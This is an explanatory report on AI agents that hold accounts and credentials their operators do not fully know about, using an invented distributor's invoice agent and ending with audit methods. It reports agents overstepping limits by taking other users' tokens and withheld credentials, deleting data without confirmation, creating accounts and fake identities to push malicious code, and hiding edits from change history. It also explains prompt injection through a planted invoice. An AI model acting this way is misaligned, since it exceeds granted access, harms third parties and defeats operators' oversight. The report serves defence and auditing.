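# AI systems that hold accounts and credentials their operators do not fully know about

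## How an AI system comes to hold access its operators do not know about

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It may read a mailbox, query a database, write code or enter a payment. Most useful systems restrict access, so an agent needs credentials, meaning anything that proves an identity to a computer system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The operator, which is the organisation or person that deploys the agent and is accountable for it, should be able to list those credentials and say what each one permits. Often it cannot, mostly for mundane reasons, such as a key that still works after its project has ended or a login that an employee lent the agent to save time.

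The resulting accounts have no settled name. Security teams speak of "non-human identities" (identities used by programs rather than people) and "orphaned accounts" (working accounts that no longer have an owner), but each term covers only part of the subject. This report uses "opaque account" as a working term for an account or credential that an AI system can use and whose existence, reach, use or controller is unknown to someone responsible for overseeing it. The term is unrelated to the "opaque tokens" of technical manuals, which are tokens whose contents the holder cannot read.

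### Authentication, authorisation and credentials

Two checks control an agent's access to a system. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, frames the authorisation question as whether this agent may perform this action for this person or organisation at this moment. When an agent works for somebody, authentication requires the software to prove that it is the program it claims to be, and the person to log in and grant it particular permissions. Much of the trouble described below starts when a system checks the person but not the software.

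A password generally lets anyone who has it do whatever the account's owner can do. An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to a service's programming interface. It usually works until someone revokes it, and if five programs have copies, the key does not show which one sent a request.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at the service itself, sees what the application wants and approves it. The service then issues an access token, which covers only those permissions and often lasts about an hour. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Agents need refresh tokens because a long task may outlast its first access token, as South explains. Hourly expiry of access tokens is therefore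 a weak assurance unless the operator also knows how long the refresh token lasts.

A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website leaves in the browser after a login, so that the user need not log in again on every page. The website treats anyone who has a copy of the cookie as the logged-in user, without checking the password again. A certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an authority that others trust. Its holder proves possession of the matching secret key without ever sending it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, list one such scheme among the candidates for agents: SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. But even a very good certificate proves only that a trusted process is at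 the other end of the connection, and does not guarantee what that process will do next, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity*.

### An invented firm and four things it does not know

The example used here and in later sections is an invented firm, a mid-sized distributor. It has about 400 machine credentials, which are the keys, tokens, certificates and passwords that its software uses. Many of them belong to service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. The firm uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers' bills arrive, matches each bill to a purchase order and enters a payment in the accounting system for a clerk to approve. The finance director believes the agent has two credentials, one for the mailbox and one for the accounting system.

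Real firms already use agents like this. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an agent at the bank BNY that validates payment instructions, and "digital employees" in finance that in some cases have company logins. BNY reportedly keeps its agents away from broad company-wide information. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, presents a scenario with less careful controls. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, on the day it goes live. The invented firm is less careful than BNY but more careful than the organisation in that scenario.

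A company's finance director is wrong about how many accounts its AI agent can use. During the trial period, a clerk typed her own login for a supplier's web portal into the agent's settings, and nobody recorded that she had done so. The agent's operators therefore do not know it has that access.

The accounting key is on the director's list, but it has a wider reach than he thinks. A credential's reach is everything it allows its holder to do, including through any further credentials it exposes. The firm wanted a key that could draft payments, but the accounting package offers only read-only and full keys. The firm took the full key, so the agent can also change a supplier's bank details.

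An AI agent uses the same key as a nightly reporting script. When a supplier's record changes at two in the morning, the log shows the key and the time, but nobody can tell whether the script or the agent made the change. Everyone knows the access exists, and someone could look up what it permits, but they don't know how the agent has used it.

A contractor connected the agent to the mailbox under his own administrator account, then left in the spring. An administrator is anyone who can create an account, change its permissions, disable it or recover it. The firm knows that the connection exists, what it allows and what the agent does with it, but not who controls it, and will not find out until it needs to switch the connection off.

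Calling an account "unknown" also requires saying to whom, because two people with a duty to watch the same account may know different things. In October 2026, several large US banks reported agents at work inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that many of the customers had given an agent their username and password. Those customers knew about the agent's access, but to the bank it looked as if the customer was logging in. In another case, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder, so the bank knew of an action that the customer did not. An auditor who hears that an account is "known" should ask who knows about it and which of the four things they know.

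### Five routes to unknown access

Probably the most common way this happens is that somebody issues a credential for a good reason and then forgets it. In *The Importance of Securing Non-Human Identities in a University Environment*, written for Stanford's information security office, Gupta attributes this to the lack of any process for service accounts comparable to the onboarding and offboarding of people. As a result, credentials go stale or lose their owners, and the institution no longer knows how many it has, what they are for or whether anything still uses them.

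Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses that found 144 of them for every human one. This ratio is a rough guide at best. It would give the invented firm, with its 400 credentials, only three employees. The firm may keep unusually few credentials, but more likely the ratio describes companies that use far more cloud software than a distributor needs.

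AI agents have added a newer way for credentials to be issued without anyone keeping track of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, has relied on a feature called dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials immediately. South points out that this leaves the server with a large number of anonymous clients, whose owners were never recorded.

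Letting an agent use a person's login is quicker still, and it is what the bank customers and the clerk with the supplier portal did. Companies do it too, either as a policy or because they have none. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them inherit human logins. These are second-hand industry figures, reliable enough to show that the practice is common but not to be taken as exact. Borrowing a login is even easier for an agent that operates a web browser. If someone has already logged in there, the agent needs no credential of its own, and South notes that it bypasses the controls that services have built around their APIs.

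The significance of the bank episode is open to argument. The coverage goes back to a single Axios report that relied partly on unnamed bank officials, and Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had seen no such activity on its platforms. David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, objected that most of the cases were customers sharing credentials with agents so that the agents could act for them, which may break a bank's terms but is not an attack. He is probably right, but the access is still opaque, because a bank that cannot tell a customer from her software does not know who is using the account, even if everyone means well.

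Sometimes a third company holds the credential. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which reaches bank data through Plaid, a financial data-sharing service. Some users give Plaid their bank login, while others approve its access through the bank's own portal, which gives the bank a chance to record whom it let in. The user may notice little difference. Businesses face a similar gap with MCP. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which must then make its own authenticated request to the final tool, such as a customer database. South reports that this second step has no full standard yet and often relies on custom code. An operator can therefore have a complete list of the agent's own credentials and still miss the one that opens the database, because a supplier holds it.

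An agent can have access that nobody granted it if its working environment contains credentials. Settings files, logs, old scripts and engineers' notes often contain keys. In a hypothetical firm, the machine that runs the invoice agent also holds a settings file with the password to the customer database. The agent needs permission to read files on that machine to do its job, so it can also get into the database. An inventory of what the firm gave the agent will not show this access. Models under test have found and used credentials in this way, but the access exists whether or not a model uses it.

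In the last route, which has few precedents in office software, the system opens an account itself. The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran it knew. The model worked out that it could win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Publishing required a PyPI account, which in turn required an email address. The first email providers the model tried asked for a phone number. It could not find a free number, and its several attempts to get money to pay for one failed, but it eventually found a free email provider that did not block it. It used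 an address from that provider to register the PyPI account, then uploaded the package.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a pair of hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent created several fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. An agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. Later agents, working on the same challenge in separate runs, found those accounts and used them.

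An account with that history fails on all four counts. No person opened it or passed it on, and AISI learned of it only after its security team noticed odd network traffic. The conditions were unusual, though. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. The two reports show that current models can open accounts and hand them over, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

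An AI system could acquire such an account through ordinary office work, without attacking or deceiving anyone. Suppose a firm's invoice agent has a mailbox, and a new supplier answers billing queries only through a web portal that accepts anyone with a working email address. The agent can fill in the form, click the confirmation link and continue with the query, leaving the firm with an account that none of its employees opened.

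### The old service-account problem

A security engineer might object that little of this is new. Companies have been losing track of service accounts for decades, and four of the five routes existed before AI agents did, because people already forgot keys, lent passwords, trusted suppliers and left secrets in settings files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give this objection some official support by advising organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. South also starts from the position that an agent calling an outside service is a client application and that the established rules apply to it.

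Most of the problems an auditor will find also occur in service accounts that ordinary programs use. Keys that never change and are shared by several programs are as dangerous when an agent uses them as when a script does. So are accounts without an owner, a named person who answers for why the account exists and what it may do. A firm that had fixed these problems in its service accounts would have far fewer accounts it did not fully know about, whether or not it used AI.

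The comparison fails because an agent's use of its access is harder to predict than a script's. Anyone can read the firm's nightly reporting script, which makes the same few requests every night. Its permission to change suppliers' bank details goes unused unless someone steals the key or rewrites the script. The invoice agent uses the same key but chooses its requests at run time, partly based on what the invoice contains, so a bill with a note about "our new bank details" could be enough to make it use that permission. South contrasts the click of a button, which is a clear and auditable grant of intent, with a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, from which an agent has to infer what the user meant to authorise. As Otsuka and colleagues observe, the same model can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so last month's log is a less reliable guide to next month's behaviour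 than it would be for a script.

This makes it hard to apply the standard advice to give each account the least privilege it needs. Booth and colleagues ask readers how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their project has not settled the question. Its page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments received and invites more.

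Agents can also pass work to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in the same document that agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents in ways that operators do not always see. A script can also call another script, but only where a programmer wrote the call. When the invoice agent hands a disputed bill to a sub-agent, the firm may have no record of which permissions went with it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles one such handover well but has no mechanism for a chain of them.

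South finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well while an agent stays inside one organisation's systems and works in step with its user, but may fall short when it crosses into other organisations or runs alone for long periods. The invoice agent does some of both. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents need a design from first principles, which seems too strong for an ordinary firm. The firm can manage most of its 400 credentials as it should have all along, and needs additional controls for those the agent can use, provided it can identify them.

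## How unknown access leads to harm

The clerk's forgotten portal login can harm the distributor only if someone or something uses it, which can happen in four ways. The agent may go beyond its task to get around an obstacle, with no attacker involved. An outsider may plant instructions in a document that the agent reads. An employee may use the agent's account to do things she could not do, or would not dare to do, under her own name. Or the AI system may have aims of its own and keep the access for later.

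The evidence for these routes to harm is uneven. Developers have repeatedly caught agents exceeding their tasks, and researchers have repeatedly steered agents with planted text. Insiders have long misused shared accounts, but there is little public evidence of them misusing agents' accounts. Nobody has shown an AI system keeping access for its own purposes, so that remains a hypothesis, although testers have seen some of the component behaviors separately.

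### The agent goes beyond its task

Suppose one of the distributor's suppliers stops emailing its bills and puts them behind a login. The invoice agent now has to match a bill it can't fetch. Instead of asking for a password, as a new employee would, it searches the files it can read, finds a colleague's password in an old spreadsheet, logs in and downloads the bill. It matches the bill correctly, the clerk approves the payment and nobody complains. But the agent has used an account that isn't on any list of its access, the supplier's records attribute the login to the colleague, and the agent may well do the same thing next month. If the colleague's login also allows cancelling orders, the agent can now cancel them too.

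An AI system can cause this kind of harm without bad intent if it has a goal, meets an obstacle, finds a credential its operator overlooked, and tends to try things before asking. The operator supplies the goal, the obstacle and the credential, usually without noticing. The tendency comes from the model, and the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models contain some of the most detailed public evidence about it.

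Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two such cases among the company's own staff, who were trying out late versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it, although it was aware that the token belonged to another user. In the other case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a question-answering bot its question in a public channel, from its user's account.

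The Slack case is the more defensible of the two. The message went out under the name of the person the model was working for, and staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine, so one could argue that it used access it had been given. Even so, colleagues in the channel saw a message that appeared to come from someone who had not written it. The GitHub token, by contrast, belonged to a person with no part in the task. Anthropic mentions no damage from either case. Two other incidents were more serious. A coding agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

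Anthropic does not say how often Opus 4.6 took tokens. It collected hundreds of observations from staff and used an older model to check roughly a tenth of Opus 4.6's actions. That check found occasional further incidents of the same kind, including some in which Opus 4.6 used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed.

The early reports led Anthropic to build a test. Testers give the model a task on a computer with a graphical desktop, which they have altered so that the model has no legitimate way to finish. They also leave an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden interface or credentials that would get the model past a login. The model should stop and tell the user. The testers record whether it takes the shortcut and, separately, whether it works around the problem in some other way that the user probably did not intend, which Anthropic calls over-eagerness. They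 run the test both with instructions that encourage such workarounds and with instructions that discourage them.

Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it was over-eager more often than earlier models, and unlike them, it continued even when instructed not to. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag.

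The finding about shortcuts is mildly reassuring, since the available shortcuts included stray credentials. The finding about instructions is more worrying, because an operator may have little control over an agent's behaviour beyond a paragraph telling it to ask first. The test cannot show how often agents would behave this way in an office, because all of its tasks were impossible, unlike most office tasks.

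Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to selected partners only. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that earlier versions used inside the company searched for credentials. In several cases they obtained credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them, for messaging services, source code and Anthropic's programming interface. They also occasionally tried to get around an obstacle after the software they were running in had warned them not to.

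Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Not all of them involved credentials. In one, a researcher asked one version of the model to end a single evaluation, and it took down all similar evaluations that anyone was running. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic adjusted the training with these behaviours in mind and believes the final version is greatly improved, but it does not claim to have eliminated them.

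The company's automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). Even this low rate could allow many attempts, because an agent uses at least one completion for each step of a task. If the distributor's agent handles 200 bills a day and needs 15 completions for each, it produces 3,000 completions a day, or 750,000 in a year of 250 working days. That could include up to 75 attempts a year, or more than one a week.

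The firm's real figure could be far lower, because Anthropic published an upper bound rather than an estimate, and many of the attempts it detected failed. But the bound comes from Anthropic's own staff using the model, and another workplace could exceed it. According to Anthropic, attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required or when a fault stopped it from finishing. For example, when it had no credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for them. An agent that is locked out of a portal every morning will have many more occasions to try than one that has the access it needs. So an operator who tightens an agent's permissions without giving it an easy way to ask for more may see more attempts, even though each one can do less.

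Anthropic had tried to catch this sort of behaviour before using the model on its own systems. For the first time, it delayed internal agent work with a new model for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen assessments. The team replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model in real use.

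In a later review, Anthropic concluded that the test had not pushed the model hard enough on long tasks. Its automated tester cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, and much of the worst behaviour is so rare that it takes a great many sessions to find. A small group of testers also cannot reproduce the variety of work across a whole company, and a one-day deadline draws their attention to the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the exercise was worthwhile and intends to repeat it. A distributor that tries out an invoice agent for an afternoon before connecting it to the accounting system has all the same problems and far fewer people to work on them.

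Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and wider access, and then watch it less closely. It makes mistakes less often, but each one can do more damage, so good behaviour on average is a poor reason to stop looking for unrecorded access.

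Later system cards report mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, again puts attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions at under 0.01% of monitored completions. Attempts to get into a service illegitimately were even rarer. In one, an intermediate version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation, guessed common passwords, and eventually got in by another route that someone had left open. In a session from Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It decided that an earlier request to clean up counted as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. Even so, reckless tool use was much less common than in earlier models.

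Anthropic claims a larger improvement for Opus 5.5, released in September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to step outside its boundaries. The testing now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, which partly fixes the weaknesses of the 24-hour test. Anthropic concedes that the testing still has limits, and given what the earlier tests missed, an operator should wait for monitoring of real use before relying on the claim.

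Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models has become slightly less favourable. In July it rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", in line with a company risk report from August. The next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk remains low. The system card for the 5.2 models has a section on how prone they are to publishing harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 did when it opened its PyPI account.

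### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

An attacker can also exploit the agent's access. Suppose someone sends the distributor a bill that includes an instruction for the agent to update the supplier's bank details before payment. The agent opens the mailbox with its own valid credential and reads the bill, as it was set up to do. Its language model receives both the firm's instructions and the bill as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. If it follows the bill, the agent sends the change to the accounting system with its full key. The accounting system checks the key and makes the change because the key permits it. The next payment to the supplier goes to the attacker, who never held a credential or logged in to anything.

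*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker cannot talk to the agent and can only alter material that the agent may later read. Kim, Liu and colleagues consider this the most constrained position for an attacker, but a highly realistic one. They also describe a variant without instructions, in which the attacker supplies false data, such as the values for a payment. For example, a bill could carry a different account number, which a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect.

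Security engineers have long called the underlying fault the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that acts for other people using its own authority. It is confused when someone gets it to use that authority for something they have no right to do themselves. In the textbook case, a computing company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept its usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A customer who could not change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Each permission was valid, but the compiler had no way to limit itself to the customer's permissions when carrying out the customer's request.

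An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it may take an instruction from any text it reads, however the attacker words it. To confuse the compiler, the customer had to find the one setting that accepted a file name.

A successful attacker gains whatever access the agent has, so an operator who doesn't know the extent of that access can underestimate the damage. The finance director believes the accounting key can only draft payments, so he expects a hostile bill to produce, at worst, a wrong draft that the clerk will catch. But the key can also change the bank details on file. If an attacker changes them, the clerk will see a draft with the right supplier, the right amount, and an account number that matches the altered record. The director needed a safeguard on changes to bank details, but he didn't know the key could make them.

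An attacker can also steal a credential, as thieves did with tokens from the sales tool Drift. Theft may leave traces, such as requests from an unfamiliar machine. An attacker who steers the agent instead may be harder to detect, because the requests come from the usual machine with the usual key, often at the usual time of day.

Kim and colleagues list access to private GitHub repositories and to people's bank accounts among recent incidents, so this kind of harm has already occurred. An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the model. In July, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, built with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. The attacks try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaks of private data or unintended payments. Against Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding with one attempt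 and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, but it ran Claude without additional safeguards, while the public versions of other models may have had some.

Even a 0.2% chance of success gives an attacker decent prospects, because it doesn't matter to him which firm he robs. If he sent equally good bills to 500 firms with similar agents, he could expect one success on average.

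The success rate of prompt injection can vary widely with the setting. In another Anthropic test, professional testers attacked agents working in a web browser, making ten attempts in each of 129 prepared environments. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, although the two models had been close on the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, at 2.0% and 2.6% within fifteen attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against either model. An auditor who is told that a model resists prompt injection should therefore ask what kind of work this applies to and which safeguards were running. Auditors should be especially wary of browser work, because an agent may find logged-in accounts there.

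Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its card, but also that in some circumstances it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Beyond choosing the model and keeping the safeguards on, the operator has little influence over how often these attacks succeed. The operator has much more influence over what the agent's credentials permit, and so over what an attacker gains from a successful attack.

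### An insider behind the agent's account

If the contractor who left the distributor in the spring still has a working administrator account, he may be able to use the connection to read suppliers' correspondence or change what the agent receives. Anyone checking the firm's records will see an agent that appears to be doing its job.

A current employee can misuse the agent's access more easily. For example, a clerk may have no permission to change a supplier's bank details, but she can give work to an agent that does, so she asks it to update the record. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but she doesn't need to plant text because the agent is supposed to follow her instructions. If several people share the agent, the accounting log will show only the agent's key, and nobody will know who asked.

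Kim and colleagues distinguish attackers who can give the agent instructions, as the clerk can, from attackers who can reach its internal components, such as its memory. They consider the second kind the most severe threat but a less practical one. Such an attack is surely less practical for a stranger, but not for an administrator, whose job includes access to the agent's components and who may still have that access after leaving.

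The model's refusal to help would be a weak defence here. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Even a stricter model would have trouble recognising the fraud, because suppliers do change banks, and a request to update a supplier's record looks the same whether or not the person making it is honest. If the insider has a copy of the key and uses it directly, no model is involved.

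The claim that insiders misuse agents' accounts in this way is mostly inferred from what they have done with other shared accounts, which is fairly safe because the opportunity is the same. Agents may also give the insider an excuse. If a bank detail is changed using a script's key, investigators can read the script, see that it never makes such a change and start looking for a person. But an agent may really have made the change unprompted, and Anthropic's system cards report that such things happen, so a guilty clerk can claim that the agent misread a bill.

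### A system that keeps access for later

The remaining mechanism needs more assumptions. The AI system would have to have an aim that nobody gave it and that persists across tasks. It would have to work out that getting access now would help with that aim later, and then obtain some without its operators' knowledge, perhaps a copied key or an account in an invented name. It would then have to behave normally, so that nobody had a reason to look, and still be able to find the access later. The harm would come when the operators withdrew the access they knew about and wrongly believed that they had shut the system out.

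Nobody has observed that whole sequence, but testers have seen several parts of it, each in a different setting and without the aim that would connect them.

The AISI runs of July 2026, in which agents used accounts left behind in earlier runs, are the best evidence so far on identities that a system makes for itself. Leaving accounts for later fits the hypothesis on its face, but the assigned task is enough to explain it. The later agents were working on the same challenge, which AISI had set, and an agent with a hard assignment has an ordinary reason to leave notes and tools for whichever agent takes it up next.

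Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.01%, because AISI counted whole runs, each of which may contain many completions, and its test conditions were far from ordinary use. The runs show that access can outlast the agent that created it, even if the agent had no long-term plan. They also show that an invented identity can harm people outside the operator's organisation. One agent used several false names to press a software maintainer to accept code. He had no relationship with AISI, and the messages may have given him no sign that they all came from one program.

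According to Anthropic, earlier versions of Mythos Preview did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the change history. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version. In a separate finding, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when testers explicitly told it to do so.

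After what it calls substantial investigation, Anthropic is fairly confident that in the incidents with Mythos Preview, the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. It takes the same view of the incidents with Opus 5. The pattern of the incidents supports this view, because the models mostly tried to get around restrictions when a task was blocked, as a system trying to finish the task would. The attempts that monitoring detected were never subtle and often failed. Anthropic also saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals when it reviewed the training of Mythos Preview.

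A sceptic can reply that monitoring finds unsubtle attempts because those are the ones it can detect. Anthropic's tests had already missed the worst behaviour once. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, the company also found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. A system trying to hide misbehaviour would behave well in those cases.

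Anthropic's researchers partly addressed this problem by also examining activity inside the model, which does not depend on what the model writes. During the cover-ups, they found internal signals associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Since the method can evidently detect some kinds of deception, its failure to find signs of a larger plan is some evidence that there was none. But the researchers were studying episodes that someone had already noticed. Anthropic's interpretation is the most plausible explanation of the incidents it knows about, but there is much less support for applying it to incidents that nobody has noticed.

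Much of an auditor's work does not depend on why an agent acquired its access. An account in an invented name is dangerous whatever the agent's motive, and closing it removes that danger. The motive matters when the auditor considers questioning the agent. If agents exceed their tasks only to finish them, asking one to list every login it has used takes little effort and is probably useful. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Opus 5, it found that the model often added work that nobody had requested. In every such episode that reviewers read in full, the model disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only in part. A system that was keeping access for itself would leave that access off the list. A system that was only covering up a shortcut, as early versions of Mythos Preview did, might omit it too. An auditor can use the agent's list as a lead, but has to check it against records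 that the agent cannot edit.

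## Finding every account and credential

The distributor has records that its invoice agent cannot edit, but none covers everything the agent can use, so an auditor has to search several and compare the results. She can start with the lists that an administrator can export in minutes and finish with the questions that only people, or the agent, can answer.

### How much firms know before they look

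Anyone trying to list every account and credential should expect to miss some. In May and June 2026, 1Password, which sells password managers, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. In *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, Atwell (2026) reports that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they reach about twice as much data as they have permission for. Of the developers, 40% give agents standing access, which stays valid between tasks until someone removes it.

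The respondents did not agree on who answers for an agent's actions. Of them, 24% said that in practice it is the head of the team or department, 19% named the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. Whatever their answer, 65% thought it should be someone else. Jason Meller of 1Password argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised the access should answer for what the agent does with it. That is a sensible rule, but the contractor who authorised the mailbox connection at the distributor has left, so somebody also has to take over that responsibility when people leave.

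1Password sells software for managing agents' access, and its post ends by promoting it. Many respondents also had limited knowledge of their company's agents. Of the whole sample, 71% reported gaps in their view of which agents use credentials, and a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access. The 41% is the share of employees who know or suspect that agents at their firm exceed their approval, and the share of firms where this happens could be much higher or lower.

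The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals in the same year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 74% of organisations use agents or automations that need credentials, and 5% do not know whether they run agentic AI. These figures support the general picture, but they also depend on what respondents believe about their employers.

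Counts taken from software are better evidence. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens (long-lived credentials that users create for software acting in their name) and only 8.5% use OAuth. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which still worked. Public code is not a fair sample of what companies run privately, but both counts fit 1Password's finding that standing access is common. No comparable count seems to support the 41% figure.

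### Records inside the firm

The search starts with the identity directory, the system where a firm creates its employees' accounts and through which they log in to other software. An export shows each account in the directory, including any service accounts, with its group memberships and usually its last login. It leaves out accounts that people create inside individual applications. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, writes in SC Media's *6 ways to identify non-human identities (NHIs)* that 67% of non-human accounts are created this way and that 57% of applications bypass the central login. The figures come from research by Orchid, which sells a remedy.

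For a firm the size of the distributor, the directory is the best place to start, although Katmor advises starting from the applications. Exporting the directory is quick and gives the auditor a list of names to match against everything she finds later. But if Katmor's figures are even roughly right, she will find most of the service accounts outside the directory.

She therefore next checks the administration pages of each cloud provider and software service. These usually list users and API keys, often with each key's creation date and last use. The distributor's accounting package shows one key with full permissions, labelled "invoice agent". The page does not show that the nightly reporting script has a copy. The auditor can also check only services she has heard of, so she will miss a free trial that an employee signed up for without her knowledge.

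The main mail and document services keep a separate list of OAuth grants, which are the approvals users have given to outside applications. For each grant, an administrator can typically see the application, its permissions and the user who approved it. The contractor's mailbox connection appears in this list under his name, months after he left. The list does not cover connections that use passwords or API keys, or grants that employees made from personal accounts. It also does not show where the outside company stores its tokens.

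A secret store, or vault, is a program that encrypts credentials and provides them to approved people and software. Its log records who has read each credential, but not where they copied it. Staff also keep many credentials outside the store. In the 1Password survey, 60% of respondents used a dedicated store, but 64% mixed secure and insecure methods. About 30% kept secrets in settings files, 26% in plain text in a code repository, and 19% in a shared document, spreadsheet or wiki. Another common practice, reported by 23%, was sending them to colleagues by chat or email. An auditor can search all of these places.

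For code and settings files she can use a scanner, a program that searches text for strings that look like credentials. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine scanners by precision, the share of alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the tool finds. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, but its recall was only 6%, so it missed 94 of every 100 real secrets. For five of the nine tools, more than 93% of alerts were false. The tools have changed since then, but in 2023 a scan that found nothing was weak evidence that the code contained no secrets.

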